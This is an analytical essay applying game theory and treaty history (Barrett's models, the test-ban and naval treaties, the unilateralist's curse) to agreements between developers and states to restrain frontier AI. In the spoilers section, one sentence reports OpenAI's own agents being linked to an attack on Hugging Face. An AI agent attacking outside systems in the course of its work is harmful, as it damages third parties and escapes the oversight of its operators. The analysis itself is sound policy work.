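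Barrett proves that, in games like this one, the number of members in a stable treaty is the smallest whole number above the loss a member takes from its own restraint divided by the benefit that restraint gives each member. The next table varies the loss in the ten-developer example and keeps the benefit at 1.

| Cost of restraint | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten restrained |
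|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten players join a treaty only when there is little to gain from it. If the sacrifice restraint requires is small compared with its benefits, two members are enough to make the treaty worthwhile, and the other eight stay out because they know those two will carry on without them.

Members can also choose how much to contribute. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization published an example, based on Barrett's early work, in which ten countries choose how far to cut pollution. Without a treaty, each cuts 40 units. Treaty members take each other's benefits into account, so three members cut 120 units each. A fourth member would have to cut 160, and its net payoff would be 5,600 instead of the 6,200 it gets as a free rider. The treaty therefore stays at three members and achieves about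 12 per cent of the gain available from full cooperation.

Repeating the game doesn't remove the limit, because a large group may again prefer to tolerate a breach. If one of ten developers in the first example starts racing, the other nine get 5.5 each if they keep restraining themselves and 0 if they race. In a game with four developers, the remaining three would lose by continuing to restrain themselves, so their threat to race is credible. Barrett shows that if the remaining developers can renegotiate instead of carrying out their threat, at most four developers can sustain full restraint in this example.

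The FAO concludes that treaties with many signatories are unlikely to demand much more than countries would have done anyway. One example is the International Plant Protection Convention, which had 81 signatories and no required minimum when FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* described it as weaker than the regional agreements.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, looks like an exception because nearly every country joined and it achieved a great deal. Barrett attributes its success to benefits so large compared with the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals on its own. The treaty still had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, which it did partly by restricting trade with non-members.

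All of these models assume that players are identical and that outsiders get the full benefit of others' restraint. The second assumption fits pollution better than AI, because a developer that keeps racing may destroy the safety it hopes others will provide.

### When everyone knows where the danger starts

In the examples so far, each additional member helps a little. A catastrophe with a known threshold is different, because one missing contribution can make all the others useless. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013), a known threshold turns the problem into one of coordination if avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. Countries then have to agree on who does what, but no country gains by breaking the agreement.

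Barrett illustrates this with a game that Milinski and colleagues had tested in the laboratory. Six players have €40 each, and unless they pay €120 between them, each has a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever is left. Half of the ten groups failed to raise the €120, but the players weren't allowed to communicate. Barrett calculates that if all six sign a treaty, they each pay €20 and keep €20. If one refuses, the other five do best by paying only €84 in total. The player who refused must then pay the last €36 or accept the 90 per cent risk, and either way ends up with €4 on average instead of €20.

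In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students in Magdeburg played a similar game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member €0.05, but all members lost €15 each if their group bought fewer than 150. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made pledges, but neither was binding.

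With a known threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all ten failed. On average, the students in those groups proposed a target of 166 chips, and the groups then bought 77. Another ten groups, which knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss, also failed.

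The incentives explain most of this. Suppose a group is about to buy just enough chips to be certain of safety, and one student considers saving €1 by buying one fewer. If the threshold is known, the student would then lose €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, buying one fewer raises the risk of that loss by only 1 percentage point. The student would save €1 and lose an average of €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the added risk and €0.05 in lost benefit.

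By this reasoning, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested that prediction with five ranges and ten groups per range.

| Threshold | Average cost to a student of keeping back a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
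|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none | 18% |

The break comes where the theory predicts. (The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss.) The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups rather than an independent replication.

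Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before its developers could lose control of it, so AI belongs near the bottom of the table. But the students had only €15 to lose. By the same formula, a loss of €95 or more would make full cooperation an equilibrium even for the widest range. Developers who take loss of control seriously would presumably consider it far worse than pausing, but those who doubt the danger would not.

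Everybody also has to accept the same level of restraint as safe. Barrett finds that cooperation is much harder to sustain if the risk only fades gradually and never reaches zero. Research that narrows the range of possibly dangerous capability levels could therefore help an agreement more than research into how bad a loss of control would be.

### How treaties decide when to start

Many treaties take effect only when enough states have ratified them. This minimum participation threshold protects the first to join, since they don't have to restrain themselves until enough others have joined. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum, which suggests that the threshold usually helps states coordinate and does little to deter free riders.

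The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after eleven states had ratified it, and together they had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, needed 55 states to ratify it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Both treaties required a minimum share of consumption or emissions as well as a minimum number of states, so a large group of minor polluters couldn't bring either into force.

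A rule based on shares can give a large state a veto even if the treaty doesn't name it. Kyoto could take effect only if the states that joined produced at least 55 per cent of the emissions that counted. The United States produced about 36 per cent and Russia about 17 per cent. When the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, the others had 64 per cent, but only 47 without Russia. Kyoto therefore couldn't take effect until Russia joined, and it entered into force in February 2005. Meeting the threshold didn't make the treaty effective. The treaty still didn't bind the largest emitter in the group, and Barrett says it failed mainly because it had no enforcement mechanism.

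The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is stricter, as it takes effect only if all 44 states it names ratify it. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, describes these as states that had nuclear technology during the negotiations. Even if each state had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 10 per cent.

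Thirty years later, nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, The Korea Times, 2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify (Persico, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, 2026). This brought the treaty no closer to taking effect because Tonga isn't one of the 44 required states.

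With nine states missing, none of them could bring the treaty into force alone, so each can refuse without being the only obstacle. Their position is similar to that of the participants in the mouse experiment who doubted that their choice would make a difference.

Nuclear tests have become rare even though the treaty is blocked. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty's organisation has also been building its monitoring system. It is hard to say how much of the decline in testing comes from the treaty, because the United States and Russia had already stopped testing before 1996. In late 2025, both threatened to resume.

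### Too low to matter or too high to reach

The ten-developer example shows the benefits and risks of a higher threshold. Suppose the cost of restraint is again 3.5 and each developer has an independent chance of being willing to join.

| Members required | Each member's gain if exactly that many join | Chance of enough members if each is 90% likely to be willing | If each is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
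| 4 | 0.5 | nearly 100% | 99% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 99.8% | 85% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 93% | 38% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 35% | 3% |

A threshold of four is easy to meet, but it lets six developers free-ride. A threshold of ten prevents this, because a developer that refuses to join can no longer benefit from the others' restraint. If all ten believe that the rule will hold, joining is worth 6.5 to each of them and refusing is worth nothing.

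But the other nine may not stick to the rule. If one developer refuses, the other nine would get 5.5 each by going ahead without it, so they have good reason to rewrite the treaty. A developer that expects this can refuse and wait for them to do so. A high threshold therefore deters free riders only if the treaty is hard to amend, but then a single developer with a sincere objection can block the treaty permanently.

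### What an AI agreement should count

Counting states would be a poor test of whether an AI agreement is ready to start. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain and France are among the 179 states that have ratified the test ban treaty. A hundred governments could likewise ratify an AI treaty without bringing in any frontier developer.

A list of developers would be more precise, but it would soon go out of date. One drawn up at the start of 2023 would have left out xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, all founded that year. The treaty would need a way to add developers, and each addition could create another veto.

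A threshold based on computing power is easier to keep up to date. An agreement could take effect when its members control, say, two-thirds of the world's AI chips, much like the rule in the Montreal Protocol. That rule suits ozone because the damage adds up, so cutting two-thirds of emissions helps a lot even if the rest continue. But a developer with 5 per cent of the world's chips might still be able to train a dangerous system. As with Schelling's whalers, the capacity left outside the agreement matters more, so a better test is whether any non-member has enough chips to train a system above an agreed level.

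Aarne and Petrie think small amounts of unregistered computing power probably wouldn't prevent governments from controlling the most powerful models. They also warn that better algorithms could eventually make smaller computations dangerous. The agreed threshold for computing power would then have to fall, and more states and firms would have to join the agreement.

The share of capable developers that must join before restraint is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a single outsider is. Suppose each of ten developers loses 5 by pausing and 100 in a catastrophe, and every developer that keeps racing has the same independent chance of causing one.

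| Chance that a racing developer causes a catastrophe | Smallest group that gains by pausing | Number already pausing before the next one gains by joining them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | never gains |
| 20% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 10 | 9 |

In the first row, three developers gain slightly by pausing, and the other seven are free riders. Even if nine had paused, the tenth would remove only 2 points of risk by joining them, which isn't worth a loss of 5.

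The result is most encouraging when the risk is 20 per cent. Once three developers have committed to a pause, a fourth gains slightly by joining, because its pause removes 5.2 points of risk. Each further pause removes more risk than the one before, until all ten developers have paused. A minimum participation threshold of three would therefore be enough to start an agreement that everybody joins.

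The last row is close to a pure weakest-link risk, where nobody gains unless all ten developers pause. Free riding is no longer a problem, because an outsider that keeps racing also destroys its own safety. But any one developer can now make the pause useless by racing, and one that thinks the danger is imaginary will do so. Anthropic's promise to delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures has a similar all-or-nothing threshold.

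The table probably understates how hard it is to get the last few developers to join. It sets the loss from pausing at 5 in every case, but a developer whose nine rivals have all stopped might expect to win the entire market by continuing.

Making governments responsible for their firms would reduce the number of vetoes and can also change the incentives. Schelling shows that a game among many players can become a different game when they act as two blocs. In the first example, where restraint costs 3.5, suppose five of the ten developers are American and five Chinese. A government that restrains its five firms gains 1.5 for each of them even if the other side races. If the other side also restrains its firms, each firm gets 6.5 instead of the 5 it would get by racing. Each government therefore does better by restraining its firms whatever the other does, although each firm on its own would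 rather race. If restraint costs 6.5, however, the two blocs face a prisoner's dilemma.

### When a leader and a laggard would join

Real developers start from unequal positions, and the leader has the most to give up by joining an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's two-player model, a player stays in an agreement if its expected payoff from racing is less than 1, the value of the agreement. They apply the same condition to the decision to join.

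With their example values of 1.5 for winning and 10 per cent for the danger, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would stay out. The laggard, with a 20 per cent chance, would expect only 0.27 and would join.

Aarne and Petrie say joining may still make sense for such a leader under plausible assumptions. The danger must be above 17 per cent, or the value of winning below about 1.39. The next table gives the danger at which leaders of different strengths would join.

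| Leader's chance of winning | Danger needed if winning is worth 1.5 | Danger needed if winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | any | above 17% |
| 70% | above 5% | above 29% |
| 80% | above 17% | above 38% |
| 90% | above 26% | above 44% |

These are the players' own estimates, and both may be too optimistic. If the United States and China each believe they have a 75 per cent chance of winning, at least one of them must be wrong. But each would still expect a payoff of slightly more than 1 from racing at the example values, so neither would join.

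Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could persuade the leader to join by offering concessions that make the agreement more valuable to the leader. It could accept stricter inspections, for instance, or give up a claim in a trade dispute. In the example, the leader needs a little over 0.08 more, while the laggard gains 0.73 from the agreement, so the laggard could make up the difference and still be much better off.

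The terms of the pause may matter just as much. The model assumes an equal agreement, but a freeze on development would preserve the leader's advantage. If being frozen in second place is worth only 0.2 to the laggard, it does better by racing, which is worth 0.27 to it, so the laggard stays out instead of the leader. Letting the laggard catch up first would solve this problem but remove the lead that made the leader reluctant to join. With these numbers there is room for a compromise, because an equal agreement is worth a total of 2 to the two sides, compared with 1.35 from racing.

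Adding more laggards makes the compromise harder to reach. A developer with a 5 per cent chance of winning expects a payoff of less than 0.07 from racing, so it should accept almost any terms. But if the agreement is worthless without that developer, it can ask for much more than 0.07, and so can every other developer whose participation is essential.

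## What can those who stay out do to an agreement?

Some developers stay out of an agreement to bargain, and one whose participation is essential can ask for large concessions. Others want to carry on as before, some see a chance to attract business that the agreement has driven away, and a few want it to fail. Their refusals may look the same, and a response that works on one kind of outsider can make another behave worse.

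### Outsiders that carry on as before

A free rider wants the safety that others provide and the customers they give up. The harm it does to a two-power agreement depends on how much business it takes. In the two-player game with a shared risk of 0.5, each power gets 6 if both restrain and 5 if it races alone. Suppose a third country takes x points of business from each power that restrains, but none from a power that races. Mutual restraint is then worth 6 − x to each. If x is above 1, each power does better by racing even when the other restrains. As long as x is below 4, both still prefer joint restraint to joint racing, but the game has become a prisoner's dilemma, so they need threats to sustain restraint.

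The free rider may also be dangerous. If it has a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, independently of what the two powers do, every payoff shrinks by a fifth. Restraint is then worth 4.8 and racing alone is worth 4, so restraint is still better. Both powers are worse off, but neither has a new reason to race, because a catastrophe would also destroy whatever a power gained by racing.

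The result is very different if the dangers overlap. Suppose the outsider's racing already creates the whole risk of 0.5, so another racer adds nothing to it. Restraint is then worth 3, and racing alone is worth 5.

The two powers can tolerate a free rider that is small and too far behind to build the most dangerous systems. If it grows, they can refuse to sell it chips or let it into their markets, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Paying it to stop is riskier, because other countries may then keep racing until somebody pays them too.

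### Outsiders with a price

A holdout delays joining or refuses to join, often to get better terms. It may be willing to restrain itself, but it gains by hiding this. Waiting also helps it, because the last developer to sign knows that the others have already made concessions, and that those concessions would be wasted if the deal failed.

In the example of the leader and the laggard, an equal agreement was worth 0.65 more to the two sides together than a race. From this surplus they could give three essential holdouts 0.2 each, but four would require 0.8. An agreement can therefore fail even when each demand is modest and everybody wants it to succeed.

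Payment is the right response if the holdout is essential and there are few others like it. The members can limit haggling by offering every newcomer the same terms. If the holdout isn't essential, they do better by starting without it and letting it join later. Pressure can also work, but its success depends on what third countries think of the powers applying it. For example, MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that Washington would struggle to organise a worldwide boycott of Chinese models because it has shown that its export controls can cut off access to American ones.

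### Outsiders that take in what others give up

Leakage is the movement of development, talent or chips from members of an agreement to non-members. A country may welcome leakage because it wants investment, jobs and tax revenue, even if it has no AI ambitions of its own and no opinion about the agreement.

Suppose firms in the member states cancel ten training runs, but three of these go ahead in a host country instead. If each run carries the same small, independent risk, the agreement has still removed about 70 per cent of their combined risk. But if a single dangerous system is enough for a catastrophe, the three relocated runs may undo the whole benefit.

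Hosts are probably easier to deal with than other outsiders, because the members control much of what a host needs. The members can make their own firms follow the rules wherever those firms operate, and sell chips only to data centres that admit inspectors. The US chip rules of November 2026, which also cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, show that governments can extend controls beyond their borders. The members could also offer hosts permitted work, such as running existing models for customers. Cutting a host off completely could push it towards a supplier outside the agreement, if there is one.

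### Outsiders that want the agreement to fail

A spoiler acts to make an agreement fail. The term comes from research on civil wars. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000, first published in 1997) applies it to leaders and parties who believe that a peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*, a summary of a 2006 article by Newman and Richmond, uses a wider definition that includes governments and nonviolent means, so it fits AI better.

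A third state might fear that the United States and China will use an AI agreement to dominate everyone else, and a company might expect a pause to bankrupt it. Either could lobby against the agreement. A determined spoiler could also steal a model from a member and publish it, or stage an attack that seems to come from a member's AI. OpenAI took a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents, so the truth about a staged attack might emerge only after the other member had retaliated. Unlike an accidental false alarm, a staged attack can also be timed, for example for the week before a summit.

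Stedman distinguishes spoilers by how much they want. Some have limited demands, which the members may be able to meet. Greedy spoilers ask for more whenever they see a chance of getting it, so concessions encourage them. Total spoilers won't settle for less than complete power, so the members can only exclude them or use force, and make the agreement hard to sabotage. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would help protect the agreement from sabotage, since each could ask the other about a suspicious attack before responding.

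The 1997 version of *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* attributes the difference between success and failure mainly to international actors serving as custodians of the peace. A US–China agreement would have no custodian stronger than its two members, so they would have to resist a spoiler together while still suspecting each other.

The two leading powers could also create spoilers. According to GSDRC's summary, peace processes that outsiders impose or design badly can encourage spoiling. If the two powers froze everyone's AI development at a level that preserved their own lead, a country that might have joined in return for modest concessions could fight the agreement instead.

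### When one honest mistake is enough

A well-meaning outsider can also do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of agents who all care only about the common good. Any of them can take a certain step alone, and each estimates its value with some random error. A harmful step goes ahead if even one agent overestimates its value by enough. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and a larger group is likely to contain a more optimistic one.

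If each of n developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10 per cent, this is 19 per cent for two developers and 65 per cent for ten. A pact between two of the ten lowers the chance only to 57 per cent, even if those two never make the mistake, provided the other eight can all take the step. If the outsiders are too far behind to take it, the pact at least gains time.

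Developers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same research and use similar tests. The next table follows Bostrom and colleagues in treating each estimate as the true value plus a normally distributed error. In the columns marked "half shared", half of the error's variance is common to all developers. Pooling means developers average their estimates and act together on the result.

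| Developers | Acting alone, independent errors | Acting alone, half shared | Pooling, independent errors | Pooling, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 17% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | below 0.01% | 4.2% |

When developers' errors are correlated, there is less chance that at least one of them makes the mistake. If their errors were identical, ten developers would be no more dangerous than one, and the risk would stay at 10 per cent. But developers with correlated errors also tend to make the same mistake, and comparing notes wouldn't reveal it. Pooling estimates removes only the errors that differ between developers. If half the error comes from a flawed test that everybody uses, the risk never falls below 3.5 per cent, however many estimates they combine.

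The members of an agreement therefore have good reason to share safety evidence with developers that refuse to join, as long as the evidence comes from varied tests. Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing isn't always wise, because the information may be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could be an example.

A developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone, by imagining that everyone else has decided against the step and asking whether its own estimate of the step's value is still convincing. In one example by Bostrom and colleagues, a lone decision-maker should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two decision-makers, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if its estimate is at least as large as the typical error.

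Majority voting helps as well. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of making the mistake, the chance that three or more make it is only 0.9 per cent. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those capable of taking the step leaves out anyone who never developed the capability because they thought the step was a bad idea. In AI, a vote among frontier developers would exclude people who had refused to build such systems because of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a country that intends to ignore an unfavourable result should get a vote at all.

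Voluntary restraint among many independent actors has worked before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines. But it lasted less than a year, and the scientists were not racing rivals to a decisive advantage.

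Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Its argument is a good reason not to suppress every dissenter, but a poor defence of a step that could cause a loss of control, because later successes can't make up for a disaster that nobody survives.

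The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one player can block something useful. If an agreement needs every developer's consent, one developer that wrongly judges it harmful can stop it.

### France and the nuclear test moratorium

Governments that leave an agreement often blame a country that never joined it. The outsider is more likely to be a pretext if the government already had other reasons to leave, or if the timing of its exit had little to do with what the outsider did.

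The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The Japan Times' *Threat of nuclear tests hasn't died* (2011) describes the moratorium as fragile from the start. The Soviet Union exploded two devices in the first days of the talks, but the United States did not resume testing, according to Australian prime minister Menzies's *Statement by the Prime Minister* (1961). In August 1959 Moscow promised not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, according to *Atom Tests*, a news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

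France was a Western power outside the moratorium. It tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961. In a speech kept by CVCE, an archive on European history, a French speaker said it was understandable that the three nuclear powers did not want to see France armed. Several British MPs wanted their prime minister to ask France to join the moratorium, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Tests*.

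*Test Ban Talks* (The Press, 1961) reported that on 15 May 1961 the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, threatened to leave the talks and resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again. He said that the Americans and British were encouraging the French and benefiting from their data, which both governments denied. If he was right, France was helping two members of the moratorium get around it. A member of an AI agreement could come under similar suspicion if an ally outside the agreement kept developing AI and shared what it learned.

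But the timing makes France look more like a pretext. When France carried out its fourth test on 25 April, Tsarapkin said nothing about it in Geneva. The Press' *A-Test by France* (1961) reported that observers thought Moscow was avoiding formal criticism because the French Communist Party had orders to support President de Gaulle in the Algerian crisis. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that three days before the test, Kennedy's disarmament adviser John McCloy had already concluded that the Soviet negotiators meant to avoid a prompt agreement.

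France also had not yet carried out the test that Tsarapkin had warned against when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September. It had finished its atmospheric programme on 25 April, according to a French document published by the advocacy group ICAAD, and did not hold its first underground test until November.

The Soviet Union had already decided to resume testing. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume in the autumn. Khrushchev said that the international situation had worsened and that the Soviet Union was behind the United States in testing. A secret CIA assessment, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), gives similar motives: the Soviet military wanted new tests, above all for missile defences, and the Kremlin wanted to look strong in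 the dispute over Berlin. It doesn't mention France. The analysts believed that Moscow had hoped the United States would resume first and take the blame. If they were right, Moscow did not consider the French tests a good enough excuse.

Khrushchev's public explanation was close to the outside analysts' guess. He insisted that the Soviet Union was testing only because of Western threats of war over Germany, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, a digest of news from the period. The United States then resumed underground tests, and Kennedy (1961) gave the Soviet tests as his reason in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*.

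China, another outsider, may have had more influence than France. It was then a Soviet ally trying to build its own bomb, and the CIA assessment says it had almost certainly pressed Moscow not to accept a test ban. The assessment doesn't say that this pressure decided Moscow's position.

Later events also suggest that outsiders' tests alone don't make members abandon an agreement. In February 1962 de Gaulle told the British that France would keep testing and would support disarmament only under certain conditions (Couve de Murville, 1962, *Telegram from Maurice Couve de Murville to Hervé Alphand*). The next year the original three signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the three members did not resume atmospheric tests.

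They could tolerate this because they were far ahead. By 1961 there had been about 200 nuclear explosions, according to The Japan Times, and only four were French. An AI developer close behind the leaders would be much harder to ignore.

### China and the INF Treaty

China was a more serious problem for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China never joined and built up a large force of such missiles. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to accept the same ban, without success. China had little reason to agree. Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty.

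The United States withdrew in August 2019. Its formal reason was a Russian cruise missile that it had publicly called a violation since 2014. But when Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave, he complained about China as well as Russia. John Bolton, then his national security adviser, had argued in 2011 that the United States should either bring other countries into the treaty or leave it. Within three weeks of withdrawing, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, and its defence secretary said he wanted to deploy such weapons in Asia.

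China was therefore probably a real cause, while the Russian violation made withdrawal easier to justify. It is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone. The treaty had survived years of Chinese missile building, and the United States stayed in for five years after accusing Russia of violating it. An outsider may do the most damage when the members already distrust each other, because each member then restrains itself without being sure of getting anything in return.

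### The escape clause of 1930

The negotiators of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 planned for outsiders. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but refused these limits. Under Article 21, any of the three limited countries could exceed its limits if it believed that new ships built by a country not bound by them materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it wanted to add and why, and they could then expand in proportion.

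Building by outsiders loosened the treaty slightly, since Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. But the limits lapsed at the end of that year because Japan, itself a member, refused to renew them when the other two would not grant it parity.

Japan then became the outsider. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in 1936 that limited battleships to 35,000 tons, again with escape clauses. Japan refused to say what it was building, and in 1938 the three members, suspecting that it was building larger ships, raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had in fact begun work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. In this case the outsider did cause the members to loosen their limit, and its secrecy made things worse because they had to guess how far to raise it.

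An AI agreement could contain a similar clause that allows its members to match, but not exceed, the best system built outside it. Matching an outsider adds no danger if the risk depends only on the leader, but it does if every powerful system carries its own risk. Article 21 also left each member to judge whether an outsider threatened it, so members could easily find a pretext. An AI clause could instead require inspectors to confirm the outsider's capability first.

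### Models that nobody can take back

A developer that publishes an open-weight model can't undo the decision, whereas France could stop testing and Britain could still scrap its old destroyers. The developer can delete its own copy and withdraw permission to use the model, but people who have downloaded it can keep running it. Those copies would stay outside an agreement even if the developer joined it the following week.

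Publication also creates more players, because users can remove the model's safeguards or connect it to other tools. Most users won't become frontier developers, since training a better model from scratch still takes a huge number of chips, but they start with a model they could never have built alone. The unilateralist's curse then applies to users as well as developers. If each of 1,000 users independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous modification safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63 per cent.

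Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case from the 1970s. Only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Readers still needed nuclear material and a large industry to build a bomb. A published AI model is closer to a finished product, since users need only computers to run it.

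Because publication is irreversible, waiting can be valuable even when publishing looks worthwhile. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of bringing benefits worth 20 and a 10 per cent chance of causing harm worth −100. Publishing it now is worth 8 on average. If a year of testing would reveal which outcome to expect but lose a quarter of the benefits, the developer could wait and publish only if the model proved beneficial, which is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 on average.

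Payment and pressure therefore have to come before a model's release. MacCarthy proposes that cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face should host foreign open-weight models only if they have passed safety tests. This could slow the spread of a dangerous model, but people could still share it privately or through hosts in other countries. The rule would be most useful if developers knew about it in advance and had their models tested before publishing them.

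A complete ban on another country's open models would be expensive. MacCarthy cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of the business use of AI through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. He also reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. If it does, the two powers may find it easier to agree on future releases, but this won't affect the models Chinese firms have already published.

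Not all published models are dangerous, and outside researchers can use them to find faults and develop protections. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold would keep rising while the published weights stayed the same. An AI model 0.1 above the threshold would become safe after 0.2 units of time if safety work advances at a speed of 0.5 and users don't improve the model faster. Until then, its developer could not remove the danger, as it could by switching off a closed model.

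## What changes when firms are players as well as states?

The governments that signed nuclear and naval treaties owned the weapons and ships they promised to limit, but private companies own most frontier AI systems. These companies race each other while their governments also compete. If Washington and Beijing agree on restraint, each still has to get its own companies to comply.

### Two races at once

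Political scientists call this a two-level game, a term Robert Putnam introduced in 1988. A government bargains with foreign governments and, at the same time, with people at home whose cooperation it needs. Putnam distinguished deliberately breaking a deal from involuntary defection, in which a government wants to keep the deal but can't deliver.

If an American company secretly kept racing after Washington had promised restraint, Beijing would struggle to tell whether Washington had approved. Retaliation makes sense if the government is cheating, but if it has lost control of a company, retaliation mostly weakens the officials trying to enforce the deal.

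The number of companies also matters. At a shared risk of 0.5 in the two-player game, China should hold back only if it thinks the American side is more likely than not to do the same. If one racing company is enough to create the whole risk and Washington can't bind any of them, every company has to hold back by choice. With five companies that decide independently, each must be at least 87 per cent likely to do so before China should hold back. If Washington can bind all five, China only has to judge whether Washington will restrain them.

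A government can enforce restraint among firms in its own country, but there is no equivalent enforcer between countries. An American court, for example, can fine OpenAI for breaking American law. However, the US government would have to pass and enforce a law requiring restraint while competing with China itself, and it may see its fastest company as an asset.

### What Washington and Beijing can order

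The US government has little formal power to slow a developer down. At the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed letting it block training runs and releases. Congress had passed no new law of this kind by then, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original version would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors announced on 19 November that stricter state laws would remain in force. Dividing authority between the federal government and the states in this way does little harm to restraint, because stricter state laws add to a national limit. California alone could in principle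 regulate most of the leading American developers.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But the party's leaders hadn't settled how Congress would handle AI, and some incoming committee chairs opposed a special panel because it would take over part of their work. Democrats also can't override a presidential veto alone, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate.

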